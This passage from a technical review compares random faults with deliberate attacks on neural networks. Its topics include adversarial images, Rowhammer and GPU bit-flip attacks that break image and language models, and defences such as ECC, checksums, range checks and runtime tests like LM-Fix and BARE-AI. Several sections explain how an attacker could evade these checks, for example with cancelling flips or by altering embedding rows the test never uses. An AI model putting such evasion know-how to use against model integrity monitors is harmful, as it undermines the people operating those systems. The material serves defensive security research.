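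*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods in 229 networks, including vision transformers. It measured both the probability of a correct answer under random perturbations and the resistance to attacks. In most cases, training against attacks improved both measures more than methods designed for random perturbations did, though those methods kept more accuracy on clean pictures. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that injecting noise into a network and also training it on noisy pictures protected it against attacks better than either method alone. Stronger noise tended to help more against attacks, while weaker noise was generally best for ordinary image changes.

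### Why is the boundary so close?

The √d result compares noise with the nearest error but doesn't explain why that error is so near. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric reason. It estimates how many dimensions are spanned by the region of all possible pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 20. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had regions just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

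A region that extends in almost every direction is likely to come close to any given picture, but it can still occupy such a tiny share of the space that random noise rarely lands in it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted. Their simplified mathematical model explains the trend but not the size of the effect. In the model, the typical distance from a picture to the region falls from about 22 for a low-dimensional region to about 7 for a full-dimensional one, while the attacks they tested have a length of at most 1.7.

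Researchers can also use noise to probe the region around an attacked picture. Sutton and colleagues expected that adding noise to such a picture would very rarely restore the right answer. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) tested this on CLIP-type models and found it true only of weak noise. Stronger noise clearly improved accuracy on attacked pictures, until it began to destroy their content. It did not improve accuracy for models trained to resist attacks. One explanation is that attacks on ordinary CLIP models move pictures into small pockets of error, and strong noise can move them out again.

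### When the flat-boundary argument fails

A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of many flat pieces, and noise can cross any of them. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes an attempt to list the important pieces around one handwritten digit, for a network with only 40 hidden units. Finding the first 100 took a week, and a huge number remained. Extra pieces raise the noise error rate but change the estimated distance very little. A thousand pieces at 10σ would together produce at most as many errors as a single piece at 9.3σ.

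Correlation between the errors in different pixels matters much more. The √d factor exists because independent errors cancel, but errors that all go in the same direction add up. Shot noise would hardly affect the classifier that uses only total brightness, but a small error in the camera's exposure would make it misclassify an image as easily as an attacker could. Even ordinary image compression can have a large effect. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on images with severe Gaussian noise, and its accuracy was 57%. Accuracy fell to 10% when they saved the same noisy images as JPEG files, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

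Random noise can still cause failures even when it must be much larger than an attack to do so. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to the camera pictures of three models that control a simulated robot arm. Two still completed 92.7% and 89.0% of their tasks. The third, which plans by repeatedly refining internal numbers, dropped from about 89% to 14.8%. Small error rates can also add up because a robot makes many decisions per task. If 1% of decisions were wrong and any mistake ruined the task, a robot that made 200 decisions would fail 87% of the time.

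The type of noise can matter too. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a robot model failed 48% of its tasks under Gaussian noise and 85% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. With a flat boundary, two kinds of independent noise of the same length should do about equal harm. So either the salt-and-pepper noise was stronger overall or, as the paper suggests, the model is especially sensitive to abrupt local changes. Chosen patches placed on the robot's arm made the model fail every time, but a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so it isn't a small perturbation in the sense used here.

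Finally, the argument assumes that no single change is enormous. A pixel can't go beyond full brightness, so one faulty pixel can contribute only a little to the sum. Numbers inside the network aren't limited this way, and a flipped exponent bit can multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A safety factor of 388 doesn't protect against a change that large.

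## How do random bit flips compare with chosen ones?

In a network with 8-bit integer weights, about a dozen chosen bit flips can destroy accuracy, while 100 random flips barely change it. The gap is much smaller in a floating-point network, where a single random flip can ruin the results.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared chosen and random flips in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image classifier whose weights take up 93,516,096 bits. They used the network's weights and a small sample of pictures to search for damaging bits. Flipping 13 of those bits cut accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits instead lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. ResNet-50, a larger network with 204 million bits, needed only 11 chosen flips for a similar drop.

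The chosen flips did more damage than the random ones because they hit influential weights and all increased the network's error. Their effects added up, as those of an attacker's pixel changes do. The size of the changes doesn't explain the difference. One bit in eight is the top bit of a weight, so about 12 of the 100 random flips should have changed a weight by the largest possible amount, and the attack used only slightly more flips than that in total.

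There are about 7 × 10⁹³ ways to pick 13 bits from ResNet-18, so a random draw would produce exactly this set roughly once in 10⁹⁴ tries. That number is a poor guide to the risk from accidents, because many other sets could do the same damage. When Rakin and colleagues repeated their search five times on a smaller network with different sample pictures, they needed 7, 10, 10, 12 and 17 flips, so they must have found at least four different sets. Even if only one set in a million were harmful, ResNet-18 would have nearly 10⁸⁸ harmful sets, and a thousand random tests would probably hit none of them. If none of those tests caused harm, the 3/n rule would show only that the harmful share is probably below 0.3%.

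### When one random flip is enough

Rakin and colleagues also tested the floating-point version of ResNet-18 and made it useless by flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how common such weights are in 19 image networks. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. They flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, in eight small networks that read handwritten digits. This would have taken years for the largest networks, so for the five ImageNet networks they flipped only the top exponent bit, in samples of 20,000 weights.

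In 18 of the networks, 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The share is close to half because ReLU suppresses most of the damage when the enlarged weight is negative. The remaining network used an activation function that lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable.

A random flip does harm only if it hits a vulnerable weight and also hits the right one of its 32 bits. For the ImageNet network VGG16, where 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable, Hong and colleagues put the chance at

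0.421 / 32 ≈ 1.3%

or one in 76. An attacker who can pick the bit is therefore about 76 times as likely to succeed with one flip as an accident is. After 53 random flips, an accident is more likely than not to have done the same damage.

Storing the weights as integers removes this weakness. In an 8-bit version of one of the digit networks, no single flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth, whereas 49% of the weights in the floating-point version were vulnerable. This is consistent with the attack on ResNet-18, which needed 13 flips acting together.

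In floating-point networks, chosen flips again do much more damage than random ones if only sign bits are flipped. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) tested sign-bit flips in 48 ImageNet networks. In many of them, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but 43 of the 48 lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten chosen flips. In Mask R-CNN, an object detector, one chosen sign flip reduced average precision from 0.38 to 0.01. The attacker had access to the stored weights but no images, and the simplest version of the attack did not require running the network.

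### Language models

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) compared random and chosen flips in language models with 8-bit weights. They counted a model as broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. Flips chosen by their search broke all eight models they tested, using between 2 and 18 flips per model.

In the random tests, every bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, and each of four models went through 1,000 trials. Qwen2.5-7B had about 15.7 million flips per trial but broke in only 3.4% of trials. The other three models broke in 0.1% or 0.2% of trials.

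Liu and Chen traced some of the random failures in OPT-125M, the smallest model, and found single flips that could break it. The flipped weights all multiplied the same activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within about 0.2 of zero. An error in one of those weights therefore had about 30 times its usual effect. The search for chosen flips used at least two in every model, so it apparently missed these bits. Its counts of 2 to 18 are only upper limits on how many flips an attacker needs.

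A rough estimate shows how rare such bits may be. If every failure of Qwen2.5-7B had a single cause, the model would have about 115 of these bits among 52 billion, and one random flip would hit one of them about once in 450 million tries. (Nobody has traced the failures of that model, and some of them may have needed several flips.)

Much of the damage from both random and chosen flips seems to come from single weights with too much influence. Liu and Chen reduced that influence by spreading each large activation over many channels. After the change, none of the random trials broke a model, and the chosen attack needed at least 79 flips. This is strong evidence that the change protects Qwen2.5-7B against random flips, since that model had failed 34 times in 1,000 trials before the change, but weak evidence for Llama-2-7B, which had failed only once.

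Galil and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they tested on 50 mathematics problems. Two chosen sign flips reduced its score from 78% to zero, and it produced repetitive nonsense. After 27 random sign flips it still scored 70%, which is four fewer problems than before, and part of that drop may be chance. But one random flip in a top exponent bit cut its score to 6%. They give this as an example, not an average, so it shows that one random flip can ruin a large model but not how often this happens.

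### The same flips, by accident or on purpose

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. The memory refreshes its cells many times a second, but if a program reads the same rows often enough between refreshes, a nearby cell can lose its charge and its bit can flip. This effect is now called Rowhammer, and an ordinary program could in principle trigger it by accident. Chipmakers have known since the 1970s that cells can disturb their neighbours, and treated this as a reliability problem. In 2014 researchers found Rowhammer in 110 of 129 memory modules, and within a year others had used it to take control of a computer.

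Manufacturing differences determine which memory cells are weak, so a Rowhammer attacker can flip only some bits. Experiments that let the attacker choose any bit, including most of those above, may therefore assume more control than a real attacker has.

Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker who caused many bit flips in the memory of a program running a floating-point VGG16 network but could not control where they fell. They used published measurements from 12 memory modules and simulated 25 attacks on each. On average, 15.6 of the 25 attacks reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. The number ranged from 24 on the most vulnerable module to one on a much less vulnerable one. The program crashed in only six of the 300 runs, so the damage was usually silent.

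*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show that Rowhammer works on the separate memory of a graphics card, using an NVIDIA A6000 with its error-correcting code switched off. The attack produced only eight flips, but a single flip in a top exponent bit cut the accuracy of image networks by 56% to 80%.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of GPU, compared with 16 in the earlier study. The increase came from a better attack method, and a beam test would not have predicted either number.

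The most vulnerable GPU in the new study, an A5000, had about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, or one bit in 23,000. In the part of its memory the researchers tested, 306 of the 16-byte words had two flips and two words had three, more than error-correcting code can repair. Random flips at the same density would produce about 260 double flips and perhaps one triple. So even these deliberate flips seem to fall almost randomly across the memory, and much of an attacker's advantage must come from influencing which data the weak cells hold.

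Low voltage is another fault that can be accidental or deliberate. An attacker who gains control of a chip's voltage settings can cause the same errors as an engineer who lowers the voltage to save energy. Either way, the errors appear in the weakest cells, so the attacker can control roughly how many bits go wrong but not which ones. A network that tolerates low voltage is therefore protected against both accidents and attacks of this kind, up to the error rate its designers allowed for.

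### Training for random and chosen flips

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) tested random bit errors caused by low voltage and chosen bit flips in the same networks in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. Their main network sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes and had 5.5 million 8-bit weights, or 44 million bits. Measurements on real chips showed that the memory could use about 30% less energy if the network tolerated errors in 1% of its bits. The memory cells prone to failing at low voltage differ from chip to chip but stay the same on any one chip, so the researchers averaged their results over 50 random error patterns.

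Small details of how the network stored its weights affected how well it tolerated random bit flips. With 0.5% of the bits flipped, or about 220,000 flips, the network misclassified 24.8% of the pictures when it stored weights the usual way, but 11.3% when it used unsigned integers and rounded weights to the nearest step instead of always down. The two versions were almost equally accurate without bit errors. But 160 chosen flips raised the improved version's error rate to 91.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

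The next measure was weight clipping, which keeps every weight below a small limit during training. With 1% of the bits wrong, a limit of 0.05 reduced the error rate from 32.1% to 7.2%. Without flips, the limit raised the error rate from 4.3% to 5.4%.

Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping helps by making the network rely on more of its weights. Training rewards confident answers, and a network with small weights can give them only if many weights contribute, so each wrong weight matters less. Clipping also makes the errors smaller, but that alone doesn't explain the benefit, because the correct weights shrink too and the network's decisions depend on the weights' relative sizes. To test their explanation, Stutz and colleagues trained a clipped network with a lower confidence target. As they expected, it tolerated errors less well, and its error rate with 1% of bits wrong rose from 13.1%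 to 29.4%.

With 1.5% of the bits wrong, the unclipped network misclassified 68.7% of the pictures. Using a separate clipping limit for each layer reduced this to 8.1%, and adding random bit errors during training reduced it further to 7.0%. Results also varied much less from one error pattern to another, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points instead of 9.2. This consistency matters as well as the average because a buyer gets one chip with one pattern of weak cells.

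Training on a single fixed pattern of bit errors did not protect against other patterns. One network trained this way misclassified 7.4% of the pictures when tested with the same pattern, but 61.6% when the same number of errors occurred in other places. Networks trained on random errors performed well with patterns measured on two real chips, including one whose errors lined up in columns. Errors in the inputs and activations were harder to correct for. Training with those errors as well as errors in the weights raised the misclassification rate without any bit flips from 4.6% to 9.2%.

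Stutz and colleagues assumed that the chosen flips came from an attacker who knows the whole network and can flip one bit in each of a limited number of weights. They also trained a network on such attacks, with up to 160 flips at a time. The table gives the highest percentage error rate they found for each network.

| Training | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 480 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved storage only | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
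| Clipping | 20.5 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| Clipping and random errors | 14.7 | 33.9 | 54.2 | 80.4 |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 15.2 | 26.2 | 55.1 | 77.4 |

With up to 320 chosen flips, training on attacks reduced the error rate from over 90% to 26.22%. But training on random errors worked about as well as training on attacks at 160 and 480 flips. This surprised the researchers, because training on random input noise generally gives little protection against adversarial perturbations.

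They point out that the random training was far more severe than the attack. At a 2% error rate, the network trained with about 880,000 flipped bits at a time, 110,000 of them top bits. The reasoning behind the √d result suggests why this might be enough to protect against the attack. If every top-bit flip had an equal effect, 110,000 random flips would mostly cancel, typically moving a sum only as far as about 330 chosen flips would (the square root of 110,000). Real flips have very unequal effects, so the closeness to 320 is partly luck, but the estimate shows how random training can prepare a network for a few hundred chosen flips.

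Results on other tasks were less encouraging. On handwritten digits, networks trained on chosen flips had an error rate of 19.4% under 160 flips, compared with 69.9% for networks trained on random flips. On TinyImageNet, which has more varied pictures, every method had an error rate of at least 96% under 240 flips.

Rakin and colleagues had found that training on chosen flips didn't help. They used only one flipped bit per training step and no clipping, which may explain the difference. The type of normalisation matters too. Under their attack with 160 flips, a clipped network with batch normalisation, which uses averages stored during training, had an error rate of 89.5%. A similar network with group normalisation, which recalculates the averages for every picture, had an error rate of 14.8%.

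The measured resistance to chosen flips also depends on how good the search is. With 320 flips, the attack of Rakin and colleagues raised the clipped network's error rate to 25.0%, while the newer search by Stutz and colleagues raised it to 60.8%. Testing with only the older attack would have made the network look much safer than it was. The 26.22% is the worst result of 80 searches, and a better search might find a worse one. The averages for random errors depend instead on whether real errors are distributed as the researchers assumed.

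## Which protections work against accidents, and do they also stop attacks?

Most protections against accidents depend on errors being independent or unusually large. An attacker who knows about a protection can look for errors that are neither. This usually takes extra effort, such as flipping three bits in a memory word instead of a single bit, so many protections make attacks harder without stopping them.

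### Error-correcting memory

In error-correcting (ECC) memory, each check bit records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When one bit flips, the memory identifies it from which check bits no longer match, then flips it back. A standard code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, or 12.5% more storage (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026, *BARE-AI*). Shorter words need proportionally more; the same protection for a 16-bit word takes 6 check bits, or 37.5%. Li and colleagues therefore consider ECC's overhead high for an accelerator's small buffers, which deliver only a few bits at a time.

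ECC works well when flips are rare and independent. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping before the memory next checks it, a 72-bit word has a single flip about 7 times in 100 million, but two flips only about once in 390 trillion. Real faults are sometimes less independent. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite field data showing that the standard code can't handle a substantial share of faults in modern memory. They recommend Chipkill, a stronger code that survives the failure of a whole memory chip.

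A Rowhammer attacker can flip several bits in one word. Two flips usually stop the program, which is bad for a moving car but makes the error noticeable. Three can look like a single flip elsewhere, so ECC memory changes a correct bit and reports nothing unusual. Researchers have bypassed ECC this way, though finding suitable bits may take days, according to Tahmasivand and colleagues.

ECC also can't catch wrong calculations, which is probably why it removed few critical errors in the neutron-beam tests described earlier.

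### Running several copies

Comparing two copies of a calculation can reveal an error, and taking the majority result of three can correct it. If each copy independently goes wrong with probability p, the probability that at least two of the three go wrong is about 3p². For p = one in a million, that is three in a trillion.

Running two or three copies of the calculation at once takes two or three times the computation, plus hardware to synchronise the copies and compare their answers. Repeating the calculation on the same chip needs less hardware but takes longer, and a car may not have enough time. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) gives the example of a car that must process a frame every 33 milliseconds with a detector that takes 25.5 milliseconds, so a second run would miss the deadline. A second run could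 also repeat the first run's error if the chip has a permanent defect.

Keeping three copies of a network in separate memories and taking the majority answer protects against both accidental and deliberate bit flips, because an attacker has to corrupt at least two copies. It doesn't protect against a bad input. If the image is too dark or someone has altered it, all three copies calculate the same wrong answer.

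Using different networks helps somewhat against attacks. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) computed attacks on one image classifier, VGG, and tried them on another, ResNet-18. ResNet-18 kept 68% to 95% of its accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with at most 7% when they computed the attacks on ResNet-18 itself. But an attacker who knows both networks can search for a perturbation that fools both.

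### Hardened latches and chip screening

Particle strikes can also flip bits in the latches between an accelerator's multipliers and adders. Li and colleagues compared three sturdier designs.

| Latch design | Area, relative to an ordinary latch | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses the pulse from a strike | 1.15 times | 6.3 times |
| Stores the bit redundantly | 2 times | 37 times |
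| Three copies with a vote | 3.5 times | 1,000,000 times |

Usually only the high-order bits matter, so a designer can use larger, better-protected latches for those and smaller ones elsewhere. Suppose 5 latches in every 100 cause 95% of the wrong answers. Triplicating those 5 adds 12.5% to the latch area, and using the smallest hardened design for the other 95 adds about 14%. Together, these changes reduce wrong answers about 126-fold. Li and colleagues optimised the mix for AlexNet and cut latch failures 100-fold with about 20% more latch area for float16, or 25% more for a 16-bit fixed-point format.

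Hardening the latches is worth doing only after protecting the buffers. In NiN, the buffers that hold filter weights had a failure rate of 3.9 FIT, compared with 0.004 FIT for all the latches in the arithmetic units. Hardened latches also don't protect against bit flips that an attacker causes in main memory.

Screening finds permanent defects. At Alibaba it found most of the known faulty processors before deployment, but found others only once they were in service. Screening can't prevent a soft error in a healthy chip, and a chip that passes every arithmetic test may still be vulnerable to Rowhammer attacks.

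### Range checks

A range check needs far fewer resources than a second copy. Li and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest activations in each layer during normal runs, widened that range by 10%, and flagged anything outside it. The processor that controls the accelerator can check one layer's activations while the next layer runs.

They tested the method with 180,000 injected flips in three networks and four number formats. It caught 92.5% of the flips that changed the answer, which they call recall. They also report a precision of 90.2%, but this is not the usual measure, which is the share of alarms that are justified. They define precision as

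1 − (harmless faults flagged / all faults injected)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 injected faults change the answer. The check catches about 93 of these 100 and also flags about 979 harmless faults, so only 9% of its alarms are justified. (The 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues omits the "1 −", which would make 90% of the faults false alarms.) The false alarms matter little if faults are rare, since each one only requires repeating a calculation.

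The check cut Eyeriss's failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT with float32 and from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT with float16. Li and colleagues left out ConvNet and the two formats with the narrowest effective ranges, because errors there seldom produce values that stand out. The check therefore works best with number formats that allow the largest errors. It would probably miss many defects like those Tung and colleagues simulated, since about half of them produced zeros.

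Ranger, a method by Chen and colleagues, clips an oversized value to the largest one seen in training and continues without repeating the calculation. In one driving network, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With Ranger, the angle was 156.91° despite the fault.

Clipping values only after the activation functions would miss some errors. Suppose one activation layer has a limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000. If a fault between them turns a 2 into a 900, the second layer won't clip it. Ranger therefore also clips values at selected layers in between.

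Across eight networks, Ranger reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong output from 14.92% to 0.44% for classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% for driving networks. Resilience improved by a factor of 3 to 50, with about 0.5% more computation. In VGG16, only 5 of 50,000 fault-free test cases produced values that exceeded Ranger's limits, and clipping those values did not reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC or parity already protected the memory and that faults never hit the control logic, where a single fault can corrupt many values.

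An attacker can avoid a range check by keeping every change within the range. The chosen flips in 8-bit ResNet-18 could not push a weight outside its format's range, and a sign flip leaves a weight's magnitude unchanged. Such flips may still produce unusual activations later in the network, but an attacker who knows the activation limits can restrict the search to combinations of flips that stay within them.

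### Checksums

A checksum tests whether a matrix multiplication is correct without repeating it. Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check has three steps:

- Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
- Multiply A by these sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
- Add up each row of C: 19 + 22 = 41, and 43 + 50 = 93.

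The results match. Suppose a flipped bit turns the 22 into 54. The first row of C then adds up to 73, which is 32 too high. The same check on columns predicts totals of 62 and 72, but the second column adds up to 104, again 32 too high. The error is therefore in the first row and second column, and subtracting 32 repairs it.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion operations, while the row check takes about 50 million. The saving is smaller for language models because, as Huang and colleagues point out, much of their running time already goes to memory access, and checksums add more. They suggest protecting only the most vulnerable layers, which recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults with a fraction of the overhead of full protection.

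The check detects a wrong calculation whatever caused it, but it can't detect wrong inputs to the calculation. If an attacker changes the picture, A changes, but C is still the correct product of A and B, so the sums match. A flipped weight also passes if the system adds up the rows of B after the flip. If the 8 becomes 0, the new sums are 11 and 7, which give the same wrong totals as C. Storing the original sums, 11 and 15, when the model is installed lets the check detect the flipped weight.

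An attacker who knows about the stored sums can still avoid detection. Flipping the lowest bit of both numbers in B's first row turns (5, 6) into (4, 7), which still adds up to 11. C changes to (18, 23) and (40, 53), but its rows still add up to 41 and 93. Random flips rarely cancel like this, but an attacker can look for pairs that do. Multiplying each column by a secret number before adding them up would make such pairs much harder to find.

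Even without an attacker, rounding in floating-point arithmetic makes the two ways of calculating a total differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance. The classical formula for this tolerance requires K × u to be at most 0.01, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative size of a rounding step. For K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in float32, but it is 32 in bfloat16, a common format for language models, which is too large for the formula to apply.

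Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the normal differences instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications on one GPU and chose a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. With that tolerance, the check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% target he had set in advance. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. The check had to compare totals row by row, because an earlier version that added everything into one number missed all the sign and mantissa flips. In another early version, a programming error counted infinite differences as undetected, although they are the clearest sign of a fault.

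Khosla injected his errors into finished products, and real defects may be harder to catch. He reports that float32 checksums failed to flag 14 of the 15 faulty servers Ma and colleagues tested, apparently because the errors were as small as normal rounding errors. Three of those servers had produced no errors in the researchers' other comparisons, so the check may have missed somewhat less than the figure suggests, but checksums still can't replace screening.

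Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so checksums on quantised networks can be exact. The remaining overhead comes from correcting harmless errors. *ReaLM* (2025) reduces it by using both the size and frequency of errors to determine whether to repeat a calculation.

Another approach uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under this inequality, no element of the product can exceed the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B, so any larger value must be wrong. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) studies such limits for language models, but recommends checksums instead for router gates, the small calculations that determine which part of a model handles each token.

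### Testing a language model while it runs

LM-Fix, a system by Tahmasivand and colleagues, runs the same test text through the model after each reply. It compares the numbers in the final layer with a stored copy from an uncorrupted model, and any difference triggers a repair. With 200 tokens of test text, LM-Fix caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of random single-bit flips in ten models and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. With one token, it caught fewer than half. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text.

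To repair a model, LM-Fix first clears the cache and repeats the test. If the error persists, it finds the faulty layer, identifies the affected rows and columns of weights, and solves a set of equations to recover the original values. This takes 1.9% to 5% more memory and is over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

The method works well for detecting flipped weights, because they are still there when the test runs. A temporary error in computing the reply may be gone by then, so the test can succeed even though the reply is wrong.

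LM-Fix detected every set of bit flips from two published attacks that make language models produce harmful text, but those attacks were not designed to evade it. A language model looks up each input token in a table that has a separate row of numbers for each token, and a 200-token test uses at most 200 of those rows. If the model uses the table only for input, an attacker who knows the test text could alter the row for a token that isn't in it without changing the test result. Changing the test often and keeping it secret would make this harder.

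Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that checking every few minutes may be enough, because an earlier Rowhammer attack on GPUs took about 30 hours per memory bank to cause a useful flip. *GPUThor* has since shown that a better method can cause thousands of times as many flips, so the 30-hour figure is out of date.

Rahaman and colleagues' BARE-AI system checks each layer's activations for unusual statistics, such as the share of zeros. In tests on two image networks, it detected 91.3% of single random bit flips, with the highest rates for exponent flips (95% to 98%) and the lowest for mantissa flips (70% to 75%). It raised false alarms in 4.2% of cases. At 30 frames per second, that would be more than one false alarm a second, so a car would have to wait for several suspicious frames before acting.

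Unlike most of these studies, the BARE-AI study tested attackers who knew which statistics the monitor used and tried to keep them normal. The monitor still detected at least 93.8% of their attacks, but that result comes from a large detector running in software. The reported increases of under 3% in energy and under 4% in chip area are for a much smaller version designed for the chip.

BARE-AI's repairs are less convincing. It replaces weights that are unusually large for their layer with the layer's average. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4% after one attack, close to the original 69.8%, but raised a small Llama model's accuracy only from 22% to 27%. The method should also work poorly against sign flips, since a weight of −0.5 is usually no more unusual than one of 0.5. The paper gives two conflicting accuracies for ResNet-18 repaired after 100 sign flips, 46.9% and 94.1%.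 The second is higher than the network's accuracy before the attack, so the first seems more plausible.

### Comparing sensors and cleaning pictures

A car with a camera and radar can check whether their readings agree. Suppose each measures the distance to the car ahead with a random error of about 1 metre, and the software reports a problem when the two readings differ by more than 5 metres. Random errors alone will cause a false alarm about once in 2,500 readings, or every two minutes at 20 readings a second. Waiting for several disagreements in a row removes nearly all these false alarms, but delays the response to a real fault.

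Comparing measurements from two sensors can reveal an error but not which sensor caused it. Both sensors may also fail together, as cameras and lidar do in fog. An attacker who controls only the camera can shift its measurement by up to 4 metres without being detected, but a larger shift requires attacking the radar too. The comparison therefore limits how much damage the attacker can do, if the software compares the measurements before combining them.

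Denoising removes variations that look random. A median filter, for instance, replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which deletes an isolated white dot but also removes fine detail. A smooth adversarial pattern can survive the filter, and an attacker who knows which filter is used can search for perturbations that still work after filtering.

More elaborate systems use an image-generating network to rebuild a clean version of the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses: One Breach Exposes the Family* (2026) tests whether an attack designed for one such cleaner also works against others, and concludes that it does. Using several similar cleaners may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

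Noise can also make an attack more effective. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined adversarial patches, printed patterns placed in view of the camera, with simulated sensor noise. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 3.4% with a patch and Gaussian noise and to 1.6% with a patch and impulse noise, both lower than with the patch alone. Testing attacks only on clean images would miss this effect.

### Does training for noise carry over to attacks?

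Researchers have given conflicting answers, and much of the disagreement comes from how large an attack they tested.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further with strong Gaussian noise added to half of its pictures (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, 2020). Accuracy on the corrupted pictures in ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. Some of that gain came from the noisy pictures in ImageNet-C, but accuracy on the other corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.001 of the full brightness range, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 28.1%.

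Laugros and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained ResNet-18 on ten kinds of ordinary change, including noise, blur and rotation. The trained network kept an average of 97% of its accuracy under those changes, up from 85%. Under attacks designed for that network, it kept between 1% and 8%, almost the same as without the training. But these attacks were 5 to 50 times as large as the one Rusak and colleagues used.

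Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, did find that training with stretched, wavy or partly covered pictures helped against both ordinary changes and attacks just strong enough to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. All three results make sense if training on ordinary changes moves the decision boundary slightly further away. That would protect against a very small attack but not one that can reach well past the new boundary.

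Training on attacks gives more protection against attacks but reduces accuracy more on other pictures. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, a network trained this way was right 58.5% of the time under the same small attack. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29.1%, compared with 39.2%.

Training a network on attacks also makes it more robust to sensor noise, but may make a car worse at driving in fog. In one network tested by Laugros and colleagues, this training raised the share of accuracy kept under Gaussian noise from 81% to 95%, but lowered the share kept under reduced contrast from 87% to 75%. Ford and colleagues found the same pattern, including losses in fog. Laugros and colleagues concluded that robustness to attacks and robustness to ordinary changes are independent, because the training left the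 average score for ordinary changes at about 85%, but that average combines large gains and losses.

Rusak and colleagues also tested a case between random noise and an attack. They trained a second network to find the most harmful noise distribution, while keeping each pixel's noise independent. The typical length of noise needed to change the answer fell from 39.0 to 16.2, so the noise was about 2.4 times as effective. This is a small gain compared with the factor of several hundred available to an attacker who chooses every pixel value. Training against the learned noise raised the required length to 95.4.

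Recent work suggests that protection against accidents extends to attacks better when noise is added inside the network than when it is added to the pictures. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* measured how activations change when a picture becomes noisy, then added random variation with the same pattern while the network ran. This protected against attacks about as well as variation modelled on the attacks. However, robustness to one ordinary change mostly did not extend to others.

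### Training and hardware faults

Engineers can also train networks with simulated hardware faults. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that after this training, MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, withstood three times as many faults before losing 1% of its accuracy. Another network withstood over 50% more. The researchers left the network's few 32-bit components out of the training because bit flips there changed values so much that training became unstable. They assumed that hardware would protect those components. As the previous section described, Stutz and colleagues found that training on random bit errors, combined with small weights, also gave partial protection against bit flips chosen by an attacker.

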